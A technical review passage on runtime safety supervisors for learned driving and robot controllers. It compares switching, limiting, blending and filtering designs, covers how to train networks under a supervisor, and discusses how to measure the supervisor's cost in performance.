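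None of these waits is needed to keep the car within its limits. The induction holds for any pattern of switching, as long as the supervisor tests every learned command before executing it. Damare and colleagues therefore treat the hand-back condition as a heuristic that doesn't affect safety. But their published decision logic returns control as soon as that condition holds, without testing the learned command proposed in the same period. The control loop in Jäger and colleagues (2026) also omits this test. One untested command will rarely do harm when the car is deep inside the recoverable set, but the proof doesn't cover it, and the test would add almost no computation.

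### Ellipsoids

The simplest recoverable set is a Lyapunov ellipsoid, which is an inescapable ellipsoid computed with the deviation set to zero. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses matrix inequalities to find the largest one that fits inside the safe region of a Simplex design. For a continuous-time loop ẋ = A_c·x whose only limit is on the lateral error, the problem is to

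maximise det Q subject to A_c·Q + Q·A_cᵀ ≤ 0 and Q₁₁ ≤ e_max²

where the ellipsoid contains all states with xᵀQ⁻¹x ≤ 1. The matrix inequality keeps the car from leaving the ellipsoid, and the limit on Q₁₁ keeps the ellipsoid inside the lane, because √Q₁₁ is the largest lateral error in it.

The two-state car on a straight road, with k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.5 and a wheelbase of 2.5 metres, is simple enough that we can compare the result with the true set. If the lane leaves 0.85 metres on each side, the best ellipse covers 69 percent of the states from which the baseline would stay in the lane. On the centreline it accepts a heading error of up to 0.255 radians, while the baseline could recover from 0.311. In most of the states the ellipse misses, the car is far from the path but already heading steeply back towards it. A supervisor using this ellipse would therefore take over just as the learned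 controller was correcting a large error.

The ellipsoid's advantage is that a solver finds it quickly and the onboard check takes only a few multiplications. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, designers have used the method on systems as complicated as automated landing manoeuvres for an F-16.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate consists of the function h from Damare and colleagues' hand-back rule and a proof that h never falls from positive to negative while the baseline is driving. Here h is used only to choose which controller drives, whereas a barrier filter uses it to correct the command. Damare and colleagues start from an ellipsoid and let an optimiser expand it into other shapes, so the resulting region can include states that no ellipsoid would.

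To test a command, their supervisor predicts h one period ahead with a Taylor expansion:

ĥ = h + η·(dh/dt) + (η²/2)·(d²h/dt²) + …

The derivatives depend on the proposed command. The baseline takes over if ĥ − λ ≤ 0, where λ is an upper bound on the expansion's error. It also takes over if, within the period, the state could leave the range for which λ is valid.

The published proof has a gap. λ bounds the error throughout the control period, but the test evaluates ĥ only at the end, so a command could pass even if h dipped below zero and rose again within the period. Testing the lowest value of the expansion over the whole period would fix this. Such a dip is unlikely in the paper's 3.2-millisecond control period, but a car with a 50-millisecond period leaves more time for one.

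Damare and colleagues tested the design on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, with a neural network controlling the voltage of a solar unit. To see how early the supervisor switches, they replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the baseline took over after 127.4 periods on average, about three periods before the voltage would otherwise have broken its limit, at 130.2. The test measures caution in only one direction, and it doesn't measure what share of the true set the certificate covers. Three periods last less than ten milliseconds on the microgrid, but the small car would travel 30 centimetres in that many.

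Finding h is harder than finding an ellipsoid. The optimisation works only for polynomial models, so an engineer first has to rewrite the sines and tangents of a vehicle model in polynomial form. On the microgrid, h grew from 41 terms for one connected unit to 92 for three. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* extends the method to models with a known error bound and to systems that switch between operating modes.

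### Computing the set before driving

Reachability analysis follows sets of states through the model instead of looking for a function. A substitute that needs less computation is to simulate many individual starting states. Jäger and colleagues (2025) did this for a delivery robot that has to stay within one metre of its path on a two-metre-wide pavement. The baseline was pure pursuit, which steers along an arc to a point a fixed distance ahead on the path. They simulated 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, about 1.19 million runs, and kept a region from which the baseline returned to the path in every run. In runs that started in that region, the robot strayed at most 0.681 metres from the path.

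Sampling can underestimate how far a robot will stray. When Jäger and colleagues supervised a deliberately undertrained network on a square track, the robot strayed 0.936 metres, which is within the one-metre limit but well above the sampled estimate of 0.681 metres. The estimate was too low because the random paths had no corners as sharp as the track's. The table shows the results on this track, each from 30 simulated runs.

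| Controller | Largest error | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Trained network alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Trained network with supervisor | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Undertrained network alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained network with supervisor | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |

The supervisor prevented the violations, but the robot then drove hardly faster than with the baseline alone, partly because of the long dwell time. The corners were 7.5 or 10 metres apart, so after taking over at one corner, the baseline drove most of the way to the next. On a gently curving track, the trained network kept almost all of its speed, driving at 0.543 metres per second with the supervisor and 0.544 without.

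The 2026 design by Jäger and colleagues replaces the samples with a proof, in four steps.

1. Find a small ellipsoid around the path in which the baseline provably converges at every permitted curvature.
2. Divide the states into cells and the curvatures into narrow ranges.
3. For each cell and range, compute a tube that contains every possible trajectory over the next 3.5 seconds.
4. Keep the cell if the tube stays within one metre of the path and enters the ellipsoid. If not, split the cell and try again, down to a minimum size.

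As the robot drives, the supervisor estimates the curvature ahead and accepts a state only if it belongs to the sets for all the curvatures the robot could meet during a recovery. On a gentle bend, this gives the learned controller more room than a single set for all bends would. But if the estimate smooths out a sharp corner, the supervisor uses the wrong sets.

The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for one baseline. Jäger and colleagues considered 24 settings of a pure-pursuit controller, which would take 40 hours to calculate at that rate, and chose two that complement each other. One drives at up to 1.0 metre per second and can recover from more states, and the other drives at up to 1.5. The supervisor accepts a learned command if either baseline could recover from the resulting state. After a takeover, it can also switch to the other baseline if that one is certified for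 the new state and has a shorter guaranteed recovery time.

Jäger and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs with each baseline alone and 1,000 with both available, reversing the turning command for three seconds to imitate a fault. The average lateral error at takeover was 0.439 metres with both baselines, compared with 0.406 and 0.392 metres with only one. The largest error in any run was 0.982 metres, almost the full metre allowed, so the set can't be very cautious for the worst of these cases.

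These simulations used the same equations as the proof. On the real robot, the one-period rule failed badly. The table gives the largest lateral error, in metres, on circular paths with injected faults for different prediction lengths.

| Prediction | 1.0 m/s baseline | 1.5 m/s baseline | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period (0.05 s) | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 5 periods | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 10 periods | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
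| 15 periods | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The model lets the robot change its speed and turning rate instantly and ignores wheel slip. A real robot keeps turning for a while after the baseline takes over, and it may be outside the recoverable set by the time it stops turning. Predicting further ahead makes the supervisor switch earlier, and only a 15-period prediction kept the robot within one metre in every arrangement.

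That number comes from trial and error, so the robot now relies on a tuned margin instead of the proof for its safety. The longer prediction also weakens the safety argument even if the model is accurate. The supervisor checks only the state after 15 periods of constant command, so the robot could leave the recoverable set after one period and return by the fifteenth. Requiring every predicted state to lie in the set would close this gap. Jäger and colleagues want to include slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits in the offline calculation, which would be the better remedy.

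They also let a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot around an urban test track, with a prediction horizon of 12 periods. Excluding the start and end of each run, the baseline took over about once per run, for roughly a second, and the error stayed below 0.42 metres. There were only three runs, so the test demonstrates the method but gives little evidence of its reliability.

The slowest of 81,749 decisions on the real robot took 4.13 milliseconds, well within the 50-millisecond period. The robot has a 12th-generation Intel Core i7, though, so a typical embedded chip would be slower.

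### Computing the set while driving

Musau and colleagues have their one-tenth-scale car compute where it could go in the next second if it held its present command, instead of relying on a stored set. A gap-following controller takes over if that region touches a wall or an obstacle. The algorithm covers the region with boxes and, if time remains, halves the time step and recalculates to get a tighter result. Its budget is 25 milliseconds in each 50-millisecond period. On the car's own computer, fewer than 2 percent of the calculations overran on average.

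This check, like other short predictions that don't require a safe end state, can pass when a later collision is already unavoidable. Four learned controllers had 93 collisions in 1,440 simulated runs. Of these, 53 happened at the highest speed, 1.5 metres per second, with controllers trained by imitation. A longer prediction horizon prevented those 53. Musau and colleagues didn't verify the gap-following controller, and they say the architecture as a whole has no guarantee.

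The same check can also be far too cautious, because it assumes the steering stays constant for a second, which no controller does in a bend. In simulation without obstacles at 1.0 metre per second, a network trained to imitate a path follower was in control 95 percent of the time, but one trained by reinforcement learning for fast laps was in control only 11 percent of the time. On the real track, most of it less than a metre wide, the networks were in control for an average of between 9 and 26 percent of the time. The 80 real runs had no collisions, but this mostly reflects the gap-following controller, which did most of the driving. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) also applies the check to moving opponents, switching when the regions the two cars could reach overlap.

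Maderbacher and colleagues combine a stored set with calculations made during operation. They simulated cars on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. The baseline steers to the centreline, turns parallel to the road and stops. Under the rules, the car may not stay on the kerbs for more than two time units. The model enforces this limit with a clock that runs while the car is on the kerbs.

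When a proposed command leads outside S, the program follows the baseline from the new state. If every trajectory returns to S or settles into a new safe region that it never leaves, the program adds these states to S. The induction still holds because the enlarged set has both defining properties. If the baseline fails from the new state, the program can search for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into S, and add it to the baseline.

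Computing the initial set took about 20 minutes, and each check during the drive takes about 10 milliseconds. A proof for a new state takes up to a second, far longer than a control period on a real car, so the baseline would have to drive in the meantime. The learned controller would benefit from the proof only when the car next reached the same place. That suits a racetrack, where the car passes the same bends every lap. After the first laps, the number of proofs settled at about 40 per lap. Searching for patches is much slower, taking four hours for ten laps of Spielberg and 18 hours for ten laps of Silverstone, so it is better done in a simulator.

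Each proof covers a small region around the new state. Larger regions require fewer extensions but leave more baseline interventions, because they are more likely to contain a state from which the baseline fails. Over 7.5 laps, regions of 0.25 units required 2,945 extensions and left 123 interventions, while regions of 1.0 units required 803 extensions and left 268. The study modeled the car as a point that could change its speed instantly, and the supervised controller was pure pursuit, not a neural network. The method treats the controller as a black box, so a network could replace it. The simple car model is a bigger obstacle to using the results on a road.

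*Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) lets the car leave the proved region for a while. A theorem prover establishes offline an arithmetic condition under which the car can reach its next waypoint at the right speed, and reachability analysis on board checks for collisions in the near future. If only the waypoint condition fails, the learned controller keeps driving. The supervisor takes over when the analysis finds a possible collision. Waypoint failures are tolerated because the proved model leaves out wheel slip, so in a racing simulator the condition often failed while the car was following the centreline well. On two other tracks, the neural network ran off the road when driving alone but stayed on it with the supervisor. However, the proof by induction doesn't apply outside the proved region, and the recovery relies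 on a target state found by sampling and on a predictive controller that isn't proved to always find a solution.

| Method | What it misses | Work before driving | Work in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 31 percent of the true set in the two-state example | One small optimisation | A few multiplications |
| Barrier certificate | About three periods of driving in the microgrid test | Repeated polynomial optimisation | One Taylor expansion |
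| Simulated samples | Unknown, and it may include states that don't belong | 1.19 million simulations | A comparison with a stored boundary |
| Offline reachability | Cells that fail the proof even at the smallest size | About 100 minutes per baseline | 0.028 ms on average, 4.13 ms at worst |
| Reachability while driving | Safe manoeuvres that need a change of steering within the horizon | Fitting a vehicle model | Up to 25 ms, occasionally more |

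### Speed control and lane changes

Each of these sets is computed for one baseline under particular conditions. On ice, the baseline can't recover from every state in a set computed for dry asphalt. *SL1-Simplex* (2020) addresses this for speed control. Its baseline compensates for disturbances, relearns the vehicle model when the car leaves its safety envelope or the measured uncertainty grows too large, and limits wheel slip so that the tyres neither spin nor lock. SL1-Simplex was tested on AutoRally, a platform for small off-road cars.

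*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents Simplex-Drive, which applies switching to lane changes in dense traffic. A reinforcement-learning controller proposes the manoeuvre. The baseline uses velocity obstacles, which are the velocities that would lead to a collision if the other vehicle kept its current velocity. Chen, Sun and colleagues prove the switching design correct, and in their simulations it kept the car safe without losing performance. Any such proof needs assumptions about how the other vehicles move, unlike a proof for a path tracker on an empty road.

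### Why a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe

Blending avoids the jolt of a takeover. With a weight w between 0 and 1 that grows near danger, the car executes

u = (1 − w)·u_L + w·u_R

Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead. The learned controller would steer 0.2 radians left to pass it, and the baseline would steer 0.2 radians right. Both commands are safe, but at w = 0.5 they cancel and the car drives into the obstacle.

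The commands can cancel even without an obstacle. If the learned controller steers towards the edge of the track by 0.10 radians and the baseline steers away from it by 0.20, their weighted sum is zero at w = 1/3. A car travelling parallel to the edge at the distance where w = 1/3 stays at that distance, which neither controller would do alone. Jäger and colleagues (2026) raise both problems and add that a designer who wants a proof for every state may have to bring in the baseline earlier than necessary.

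Some blends are safe despite this objection. If the next state depends linearly on the command and the recoverable set is convex, as an ellipsoid is, then any blend of two commands that each lead into the set also leads into it. This argument fails for the obstacle because the safe states on either side of it don't form a convex set. It also doesn't apply when u_L alone would lead out of the set, which is when the supervisor has to act.

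A proof from the deviation-bound design can also apply to a blend. Rearranging the blend formula gives u = u_R + (1 − w)·(u_L − u_R), so the deviation is (1 − w)·(u_L − u_R). If the supervisor keeps w high enough for this deviation to stay within Δ_max, the proof of a baseline for that bound also covers the blend. The Black-Box Simplex Architecture, which replaces the advance proof of the baseline with runtime checks, includes a way to blend commands safely in systems with several vehicles or robots.

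### Choosing between the four

| | Limiting | Switching | Blending | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof effort | Baseline must withstand every deviation up to Δ_max | Baseline needs a proof only for driving alone, but someone must find its recoverable set | Every mixture that can occur needs a proof | Needs a margin function or a safe end state that respects the steering limits |
| Smoothness | No jump from clipping if both commands change smoothly | Jump of up to the full difference at each takeover | Smoothest if the weight changes gradually | Smooth far from the limit, may chatter near it |
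| Computation | Clipping is almost free, but predicting the error and optimising took up to 29 ms | Well under 5 ms with a stored set, 25 ms or more with reachability on board | Two commands and a weight, plus any check on the result | Usually an optimisation in every period |
| Freedom for the learned controller | Never more than Δ_max from the baseline | Complete inside the recoverable set, none during the dwell time | Complete far from danger, then shrinking | Any command that meets the constraint |

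Switching suits a learned controller that drives well and fails rarely but badly. The controller keeps its full performance, and the jolt of a takeover is acceptable because it happens rarely. Switching works poorly with a controller that normally drives close to the limit, as the fast-lap network in Musau and colleagues' tests showed, unless the designers can find nearly all of the recoverable set.

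For lane keeping on a road, limiting is the better choice if a modest Δ_max already provides most of the benefit. Passengers feel no takeovers, and the supervisor can enforce the bound on the command without knowing exactly where the car is. A filter is worth its extra work when the useful commands are far from anything the baseline would do, as in drifting. Blending is hard to recommend as the only protection. It makes more sense for softening a takeover, but even then the supervisor should begin the transition while u_L is still acceptable, test the blended command in every period, and execute u_R outright if the blended command fails the test.

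## Training the learned controller to work under a supervisor

A network trained without a supervisor learns what happens when the car executes its command u_L, but under a supervisor the car sometimes executes a different command. Engineers can accept this mismatch and add the supervisor after training, or they can include the baseline and the supervisor in the training simulator so that the network learns to drive with them. The baseline's proof holds either way, but the choice affects how well the car drives and how often the supervisor intervenes.

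### Training alone or inside the loop

A network that trains without the supervisor explores freely and will try poor commands that take the car off the track. This is harmless in a simulator but not on a real car. If the supervisor is part of the training loop, it blocks the worst commands, so training spends less time on crashes, but the network can explore only what the supervisor allows.

If the supervisor clips proposals to a deviation bound during training, the reward can fail to distinguish between proposals outside the bound. For example, if the baseline steering command is 0.05 radians and the bound is 0.15, proposals of 0.25 and 0.35 both make the car steer at 0.20. The car's motion and the reward are the same in both cases, so the reward doesn't steer training toward the smaller proposal.

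The two methods also expose the network to different states. A network trained alone never encounters the situations a supervisor creates, such as entering a bend more slowly than the network proposed. In Lelkó and Németh's 2024 design, the network's only inputs are the track points ahead, so its steering can't account for the supervisor slowing the car and may not suit the lower speed. A network trained inside the loop does encounter these situations but rarely experiences large errors, so it may respond badly if the supervisor ever fails to prevent one.

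Lelkó and Németh don't make clear whether they trained the network alone or under the supervisor. They call the training and the design of the baseline independent processes, but their list of design steps puts the baseline and the supervisor into the training environment. Training under the supervisor also creates a circular dependency, because their search for Δ_max needs a trained network, but a network can't train under the supervisor until Δ_max has a value. An engineer could train the network alone, use it to choose Δ_max, and then continue training under the supervisor.

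Lelkó and Németh (2025) train their steering controller alone and add the supervisor afterwards. In their LPV framework from the same year, Németh and colleagues instead train the network with the supervisor in place, to improve the performance of the complete system rather than that of the network alone.

### Proximal policy optimisation on simulated tracks

Both of Lelkó and Németh's controllers learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses two networks. The actor outputs a probability distribution over commands, from which the simulator draws one at each step. The critic estimates the sum of future rewards from the current state. If the rewards after a command turn out higher than the critic estimated, the command has a positive advantage Â, and the algorithm makes it more likely. It does so by maximising the average of

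min(r·Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â)

where r is the command's probability under the new actor divided by its probability under the old one. In the 2025 design ε is 0.2, so raising a good command's probability by more than 20 percent in one update brings no further gain. This prevents a few lucky laps from changing the driving completely. Future rewards lose 3 percent of their weight per 0.05-second step, so a reward one second ahead counts for 54 percent of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds ahead for about 5 percent.

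The 2024 simulator builds its tracks from straights and bends. It adds noise to the track points that grows with their distance from the car, delays every command by a constant amount to imitate communication and hardware delays, and slightly varies the vehicle's parameters. In the example runs, the reward stopped improving after about a million steps, or 24 to 30 minutes of computing. The network is small, with hidden layers of 16, 32 and 64 neurons and roughly 3,000 weights.

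When the car leaves the track, the 2024 simulator applies a large penalty but lets the run continue, so the network is trained on driving back. The 2025 simulator ends the run. Letting the run continue seems more useful under a supervisor that bounds deviation, because the learned controller still influences the steering while the car recovers.

### How far the reward weights move the result

Lelkó and Németh varied the two weights in their 2024 reward, A on the squared lateral error and B on the squared steering angle, and obtained these results in simulation.

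| A | B | Largest lateral error | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.75 m | 12.5 s |
| 10 | 0 | 0.54 m | 12.85 s |
| 25 | 0 | 0.29 m | 13.55 s |
| 30 | 0 | 0.26 m | 13.55 s |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.66 m | 13.4 s |
| 25 | 0.8 | 0.21 m | 14.6 s |

As the error shrinks, each centimetre removed adds more lap time. Raising A from 0.01 to 10 removed 21 centimetres of error and added 0.35 seconds per lap, while raising it to 30 removed another 28 centimetres and added another 0.70 seconds. The steering penalty suppressed the oscillations that come with a high A, but because it applies to the steering angle itself, it also penalises holding a steady line through a bend. The 2025 reward instead penalises the change in angle from one step to the next. In one example, it also applies no penalty to lateral errors of up to 5 centimetres, to avoid needless corrections.

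None of these weights sets a limit on the lateral error, and nobody could have predicted the largest error from the weight. A shortcut that gains extra progress g in one step with lateral error e is worthwhile if g exceeds A·e², so it is worthwhile for errors up to √(g/A), where g depends on the track. If g stays the same, tripling A should reduce the largest error to 58 percent of its previous value. Raising A from 10 to 30 reduced it to 48 percent, which is similar. But raising A from 0.01 to 10 should have reduced it by a factor of more than 30, and it fell by only 28 percent.

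Training also optimises an average, which hides rare failures. A car that strays two metres from the path in one step out of 10,000 and otherwise follows it perfectly gets the same average penalty as a car with a constant error of two centimetres. The designer also can't keep raising the penalty weights, because once the penalties outweigh the reward for progress, the car earns less by driving than the zero it gets for standing still.

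### Which command the reward belongs to

When the supervisor changes a command during training, the algorithm has to credit the resulting reward to either the proposed command or the executed one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the critic on the executed command, because otherwise the critic would attribute outcomes to commands the vehicle never carried out.

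This advice causes a problem for PPO. The ratio r compares how likely the old and new actors are to propose a command, so the command must come from the actor's own distribution. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) therefore records the proposed command with the reward and next state that followed from the executed one. This is consistent if the supervisor is treated as part of the car. The network then learns what happens when it proposes a command, not what would happen if the car executed it. Off-policy algorithms can learn from commands that another controller chose, so they can use either the proposed or the executed command.

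To discourage proposals that the supervisor has to change, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward:

R − α·(u_L − u)²

In the example with the 0.15-radian bound, a proposal of 0.35 radians now incurs nine times the penalty of one of 0.25, although the car steers at 0.20 in both cases. In principle the penalty doesn't slow the car down, since the network can avoid it by proposing 0.20. But proposals vary randomly during training, so if they are centered on the edge of the bound, many will exceed it. A large α therefore trains the network to keep its proposals some distance inside the bound.

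Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested their training changes on a simulated quadrotor and a real Crazyflie drone. A controller trained without the filter tracked its path poorly once they added it, while a controller trained with the filter and the penalty flew more smoothly and accurately. They also started each training run from a state in which the filter could find a safe manoeuvre. Together with filtering, this eliminated constraint violations during training.

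### Does training under a supervisor cost performance?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a controller under a safety filter need not lower the best performance it can safely reach. The proof assumes an ideal filter, which changes a command only if that command would take the vehicle out of the largest set of states in which it can remain safe. This filter leaves a safe controller's commands unchanged, so the best result with the filter is at least as good as that of the best safe controller. It can't be better, because everything the filter lets through is safe. The two results are therefore equal, provided that the same filter stays in place after training.

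A deviation-bound supervisor isn't ideal in this sense, since it also blocks safe commands that are too far from u_R. But the same argument works if "safe" is replaced with "permitted", so training inside the loop can in principle find the best driving that the supervisor permits. This requires the supervisor to respond the same way whenever the network's inputs are the same. An H-infinity baseline can violate this requirement because it has internal states, so u_R can differ at the same position on the track. Giving the network u_R as an input would help. A switching supervisor with a dwell time has a similar problem unless the network also receives the remaining dwell time.

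Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled robot, with five random seeds per method. In the first task the robot had to reach a goal between obstacles, and in the second it had to circle quickly inside a square wall. One filter checked that the robot could still stop after each command, and it allowed no violations in 100,000 training steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second. Another filter, which used a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with the unfiltered methods. By the end of training, the filtered controllers earned as much reward as the unfiltered ones, and on the circling task the controller trained with the stopping check earned clearly more. A filter can't raise the best achievable reward, so that controller must have learned more efficiently.

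*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a larger effect for controllers that choose both a command and the time until the next one. Longer intervals are better because they require less communication. Removing runtime assurance and its penalty shortened the average interval from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart-pole and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor. The experiment removed the override and the penalty together, so it can't separate their effects.

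Researchers disagree about how much penalty to include. *FAITH* (2026) trains a controller through a learned filter with no safety term in the controller's reward, and notes that the result is equivalent to the best safe controller only if the filter is perfect. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also relies on using the same filter in training and deployment, so that the controller learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

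### Dependence on the supervisor

A controller depends on its supervisor if it drives safely and successfully only while the supervisor corrects it. The equivalence proof doesn't rule this out. A network that steers toward the wall in every bend can count as optimal as long as the supervisor corrects its steering and the executed commands are good.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues don't regard a controller's dependence on the filter as a problem if the filter always stays active, but it still matters for a car because every intervention relies on the supervisor's vehicle model and sensors. In Lelkó and Németh's design, frequent violations of the predicted lateral limit would also trigger more runs of the slow optimisation.

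Removing the supervisor in simulation shows how much a controller depends on it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers in 88 arrangements and tested each one with runtime assurance on and off. The table gives their results for controllers trained with PPO and a switching supervisor to dock a simulated spacecraft without exceeding speed limits. Each row averages ten controllers, with 100 test runs each.

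| Training | Docked, supervisor on | Steps with intervention | Docked, supervisor off | Steps with violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no penalty | 60% | 269 | 47% | 132 |
| Alone, violations penalised | 67% | 1.0 | 68% | 1.1 |
| Under supervisor, no penalty | 85% | 242 | 83% | 155 |
| Under supervisor, interventions penalised | 88% | 1.1 | 89% | 1.2 |
| Under supervisor, executed command recorded | 0% | 371 | 0% | 18 |

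The third row shows why a test must count violations as well as successes. Those controllers docked almost as often without the supervisor, but they broke a speed limit in 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. The penalty reduced this to about one step per run. Recording the executed command ruined the training, and the last row has only 18 violations because its runs ended after 18 steps on average. On a pendulum, recording the executed command also harmed PPO but not the off-policy algorithm, as expected from the role of r.

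With a different supervisor, which simulates its backup controller instead of using a stored safe set, the dependence was more obvious. Controllers trained without a penalty docked in 92 percent of runs with the supervisor and 34 percent without it. The penalty narrowed the gap to 73 percent with the supervisor and 46 percent without it. In the three-dimensional version of the task, controllers trained with the penalty showed no dependence. Hamilton and colleagues attribute part of this variation to the random seed, so results from a single trained network are weak evidence about a training method.

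They conclude that training without the supervisor, with a penalty for violations, works best overall, but they judge controllers by how well they perform without the supervisor. If a car always has a supervisor, performance with the supervisor on matters more, and the controllers trained under it did better on that measure in the table.

### Neural Simplex: retraining after a takeover

Training can also continue after deployment. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use each takeover by the baseline as an opportunity to correct the network:

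1. The network proposes a command that would leave the recoverable set, and the baseline takes over.
2. While the baseline drives, the network keeps proposing commands that the vehicle doesn't execute.
3. A simulation predicts one step ahead for each proposal. Unrecoverable proposals receive a large negative reward, and the others receive the usual performance reward.
4. The training algorithm updates the network with these samples at every step.
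5. The network regains control once the vehicle is far enough from the switching boundary, or once a simulation predicts no new takeover in the near future.

The training samples contain the network's own proposals, never the baseline's commands, because imitating the baseline could reduce performance. Phan and colleagues first compared two ways of training a pendulum controller. When they replaced unrecoverable commands and trained on the replacements, the controllers proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. When they penalised such commands and ended the run safely, the controllers proposed none. The second method changes the recorded command, the reward and the length of the run at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered most. Hamilton and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty accounts for much of the difference.

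In the main experiment, a simulated rover had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. After five million steps of initial training, the rover completed 10,000 runs under the full system, and the baseline took over in 456 of them. These takeovers supplied about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the baseline from 1,000 starting points.

| | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
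|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because the takeovers concentrated the training on situations the network handled badly. But the obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the test shows only that the network corrected its mistakes on a familiar course.

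In a second experiment, Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained a controller for an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin. The baseline, which switches the pump off, took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The controller produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none after. The paper reports 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with at least one update for each of the 250 takeovers.

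On a car, the one-step predictions would come from a vehicle model. If wheel slip caused the takeover and the model leaves slip out, retraining can't teach the network to avoid wheel slip. Retraining also changes the network while the car is in service. This doesn't affect the baseline's proof, but earlier measurements of speed, comfort and intervention rate no longer describe the network. An engineer could instead collect the samples on the road, retrain the network offline, and test the new version with the supervisor on and off before installing it.

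## Measuring what the supervisor costs in performance

An engineer can also test a new network with the supervisor on and off to measure how much the supervisor worsens a secondary result, such as lap time. The two lap times alone aren't enough, because the unsupervised car may be fast only until it leaves the track, and most of the supervised car's speed may come from the baseline controller.

### Three controllers on the same track

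A fair test runs the learned controller alone, the baseline alone and the supervised system. All three drive the same tracks from the same starting states, with the same speed limit, grip and measurement noise. If their times are T_L, T_R and T_S, the share of the learned controller's advantage that survives supervision is

S = (T_R − T_S)/(T_R − T_L)

S is 1 if the supervised car is as fast as the learned controller alone, 0 if it is only as fast as the baseline, and negative if it is slower than the baseline.

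Lelkó and Németh (2025) made this three-way comparison in simulation, with a learned controller that only steered while the car held a constant speed. The baseline took 28.4 seconds, the learned controller 22.2 and the supervised system 22.7. Supervision added 2.3 percent to the learned controller's time, and S is 5.7/6.2, or 92 percent. At constant speed, a controller can save time only by driving a shorter path, and the learned controller's path was 22 percent shorter than the baseline's. The supervisor therefore allowed most of the corner cutting. The test did not cover learned controllers that also choose the speed.

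The same formula works for average speeds with the signs reversed. On the square track in Jäger and colleagues' 2025 tests, the supervised delivery robot kept only about 1 percent of the trained network's speed advantage over the baseline, so the baseline alone would have been almost as fast there.

S becomes unreliable when the learned controller has only a small advantage. If the baseline needs 10.0 seconds and the learned controller 9.8, an error of 0.1 seconds in the supervised time changes S by 50 percentage points. The advantage over a good conventional controller may well be that small. The racing policy in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* beat a predictive controller's fastest lap by 0.078 seconds on a 17-metre track. At an average of 3.5 metres per second, a lap takes 4.9 seconds, so the advantage would be 1.6 percent. A supervisor that added 2.3 percent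 to the lap time would more than cancel it, and the engineer would do better to use the predictive controller alone.

### Counting failures

Average lap times usually include only completed laps, which makes a controller that fails on the difficult ones look better than it is. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) are open about this in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*. Their safety filter uses a neural network to estimate whether a car can still stay on the track, given its state, the track edges ahead and an assumed level of grip. A simulated run ends as soon as the car leaves the track, and the average speed covers only completed runs. They give no speed for the unfiltered controller because it completed no runs.

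*Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing via Trajectory Guidance* (2026) measures lap progress, the percentage of the track the car covers before it collides or runs off, so even an unfinished lap provides information. It also counts how often the car exceeds its yaw-rate limits, which can show that a controller finished the lap by luck.

Where a failure only costs time, as on a test track, lap times and failures fit on one scale. If a controller completes a lap with probability p and each failure costs F seconds, including the time already driven, the average time per completed lap is

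T_eff = T + F·(1 − p)/p

where T is the time of a completed lap. On a public road, no number of seconds makes up for leaving the lane. The comparison should then include only controllers that respect the safety limit, and the fastest of these is the proper reference.

### Intervention rate and smoothness

The intervention rate is the share of control steps in which the executed command differs from u_L. It helps explain a loss of performance but does not measure it. Sahin and colleagues compared their filter with a more cautious version that assumes the worst grip within 10 percent of the estimate. On 11 tracks absent from the network's training data, the cautious version intervened slightly less often than the standard one, in 72.3 percent of steps compared with 74.2 percent, but drove 3 percent slower, at 12.66 metres per second instead of 13.07.

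The size of the corrections is more informative than their frequency. In tests on a full-size electric car, a professional driver deliberately tried to leave the track, and the filter changed 84 percent of the driver's commands. The rate was between 81 and 94 percent on every part of the track, but the torque corrections were about twice as large in the tightest corner. An engineer should therefore record the average difference between u and u_L, separately for steering and speed. The engineer should also measure the rate over repeated runs, since it differed by 23 percentage points between two consecutive drives with the same settings.

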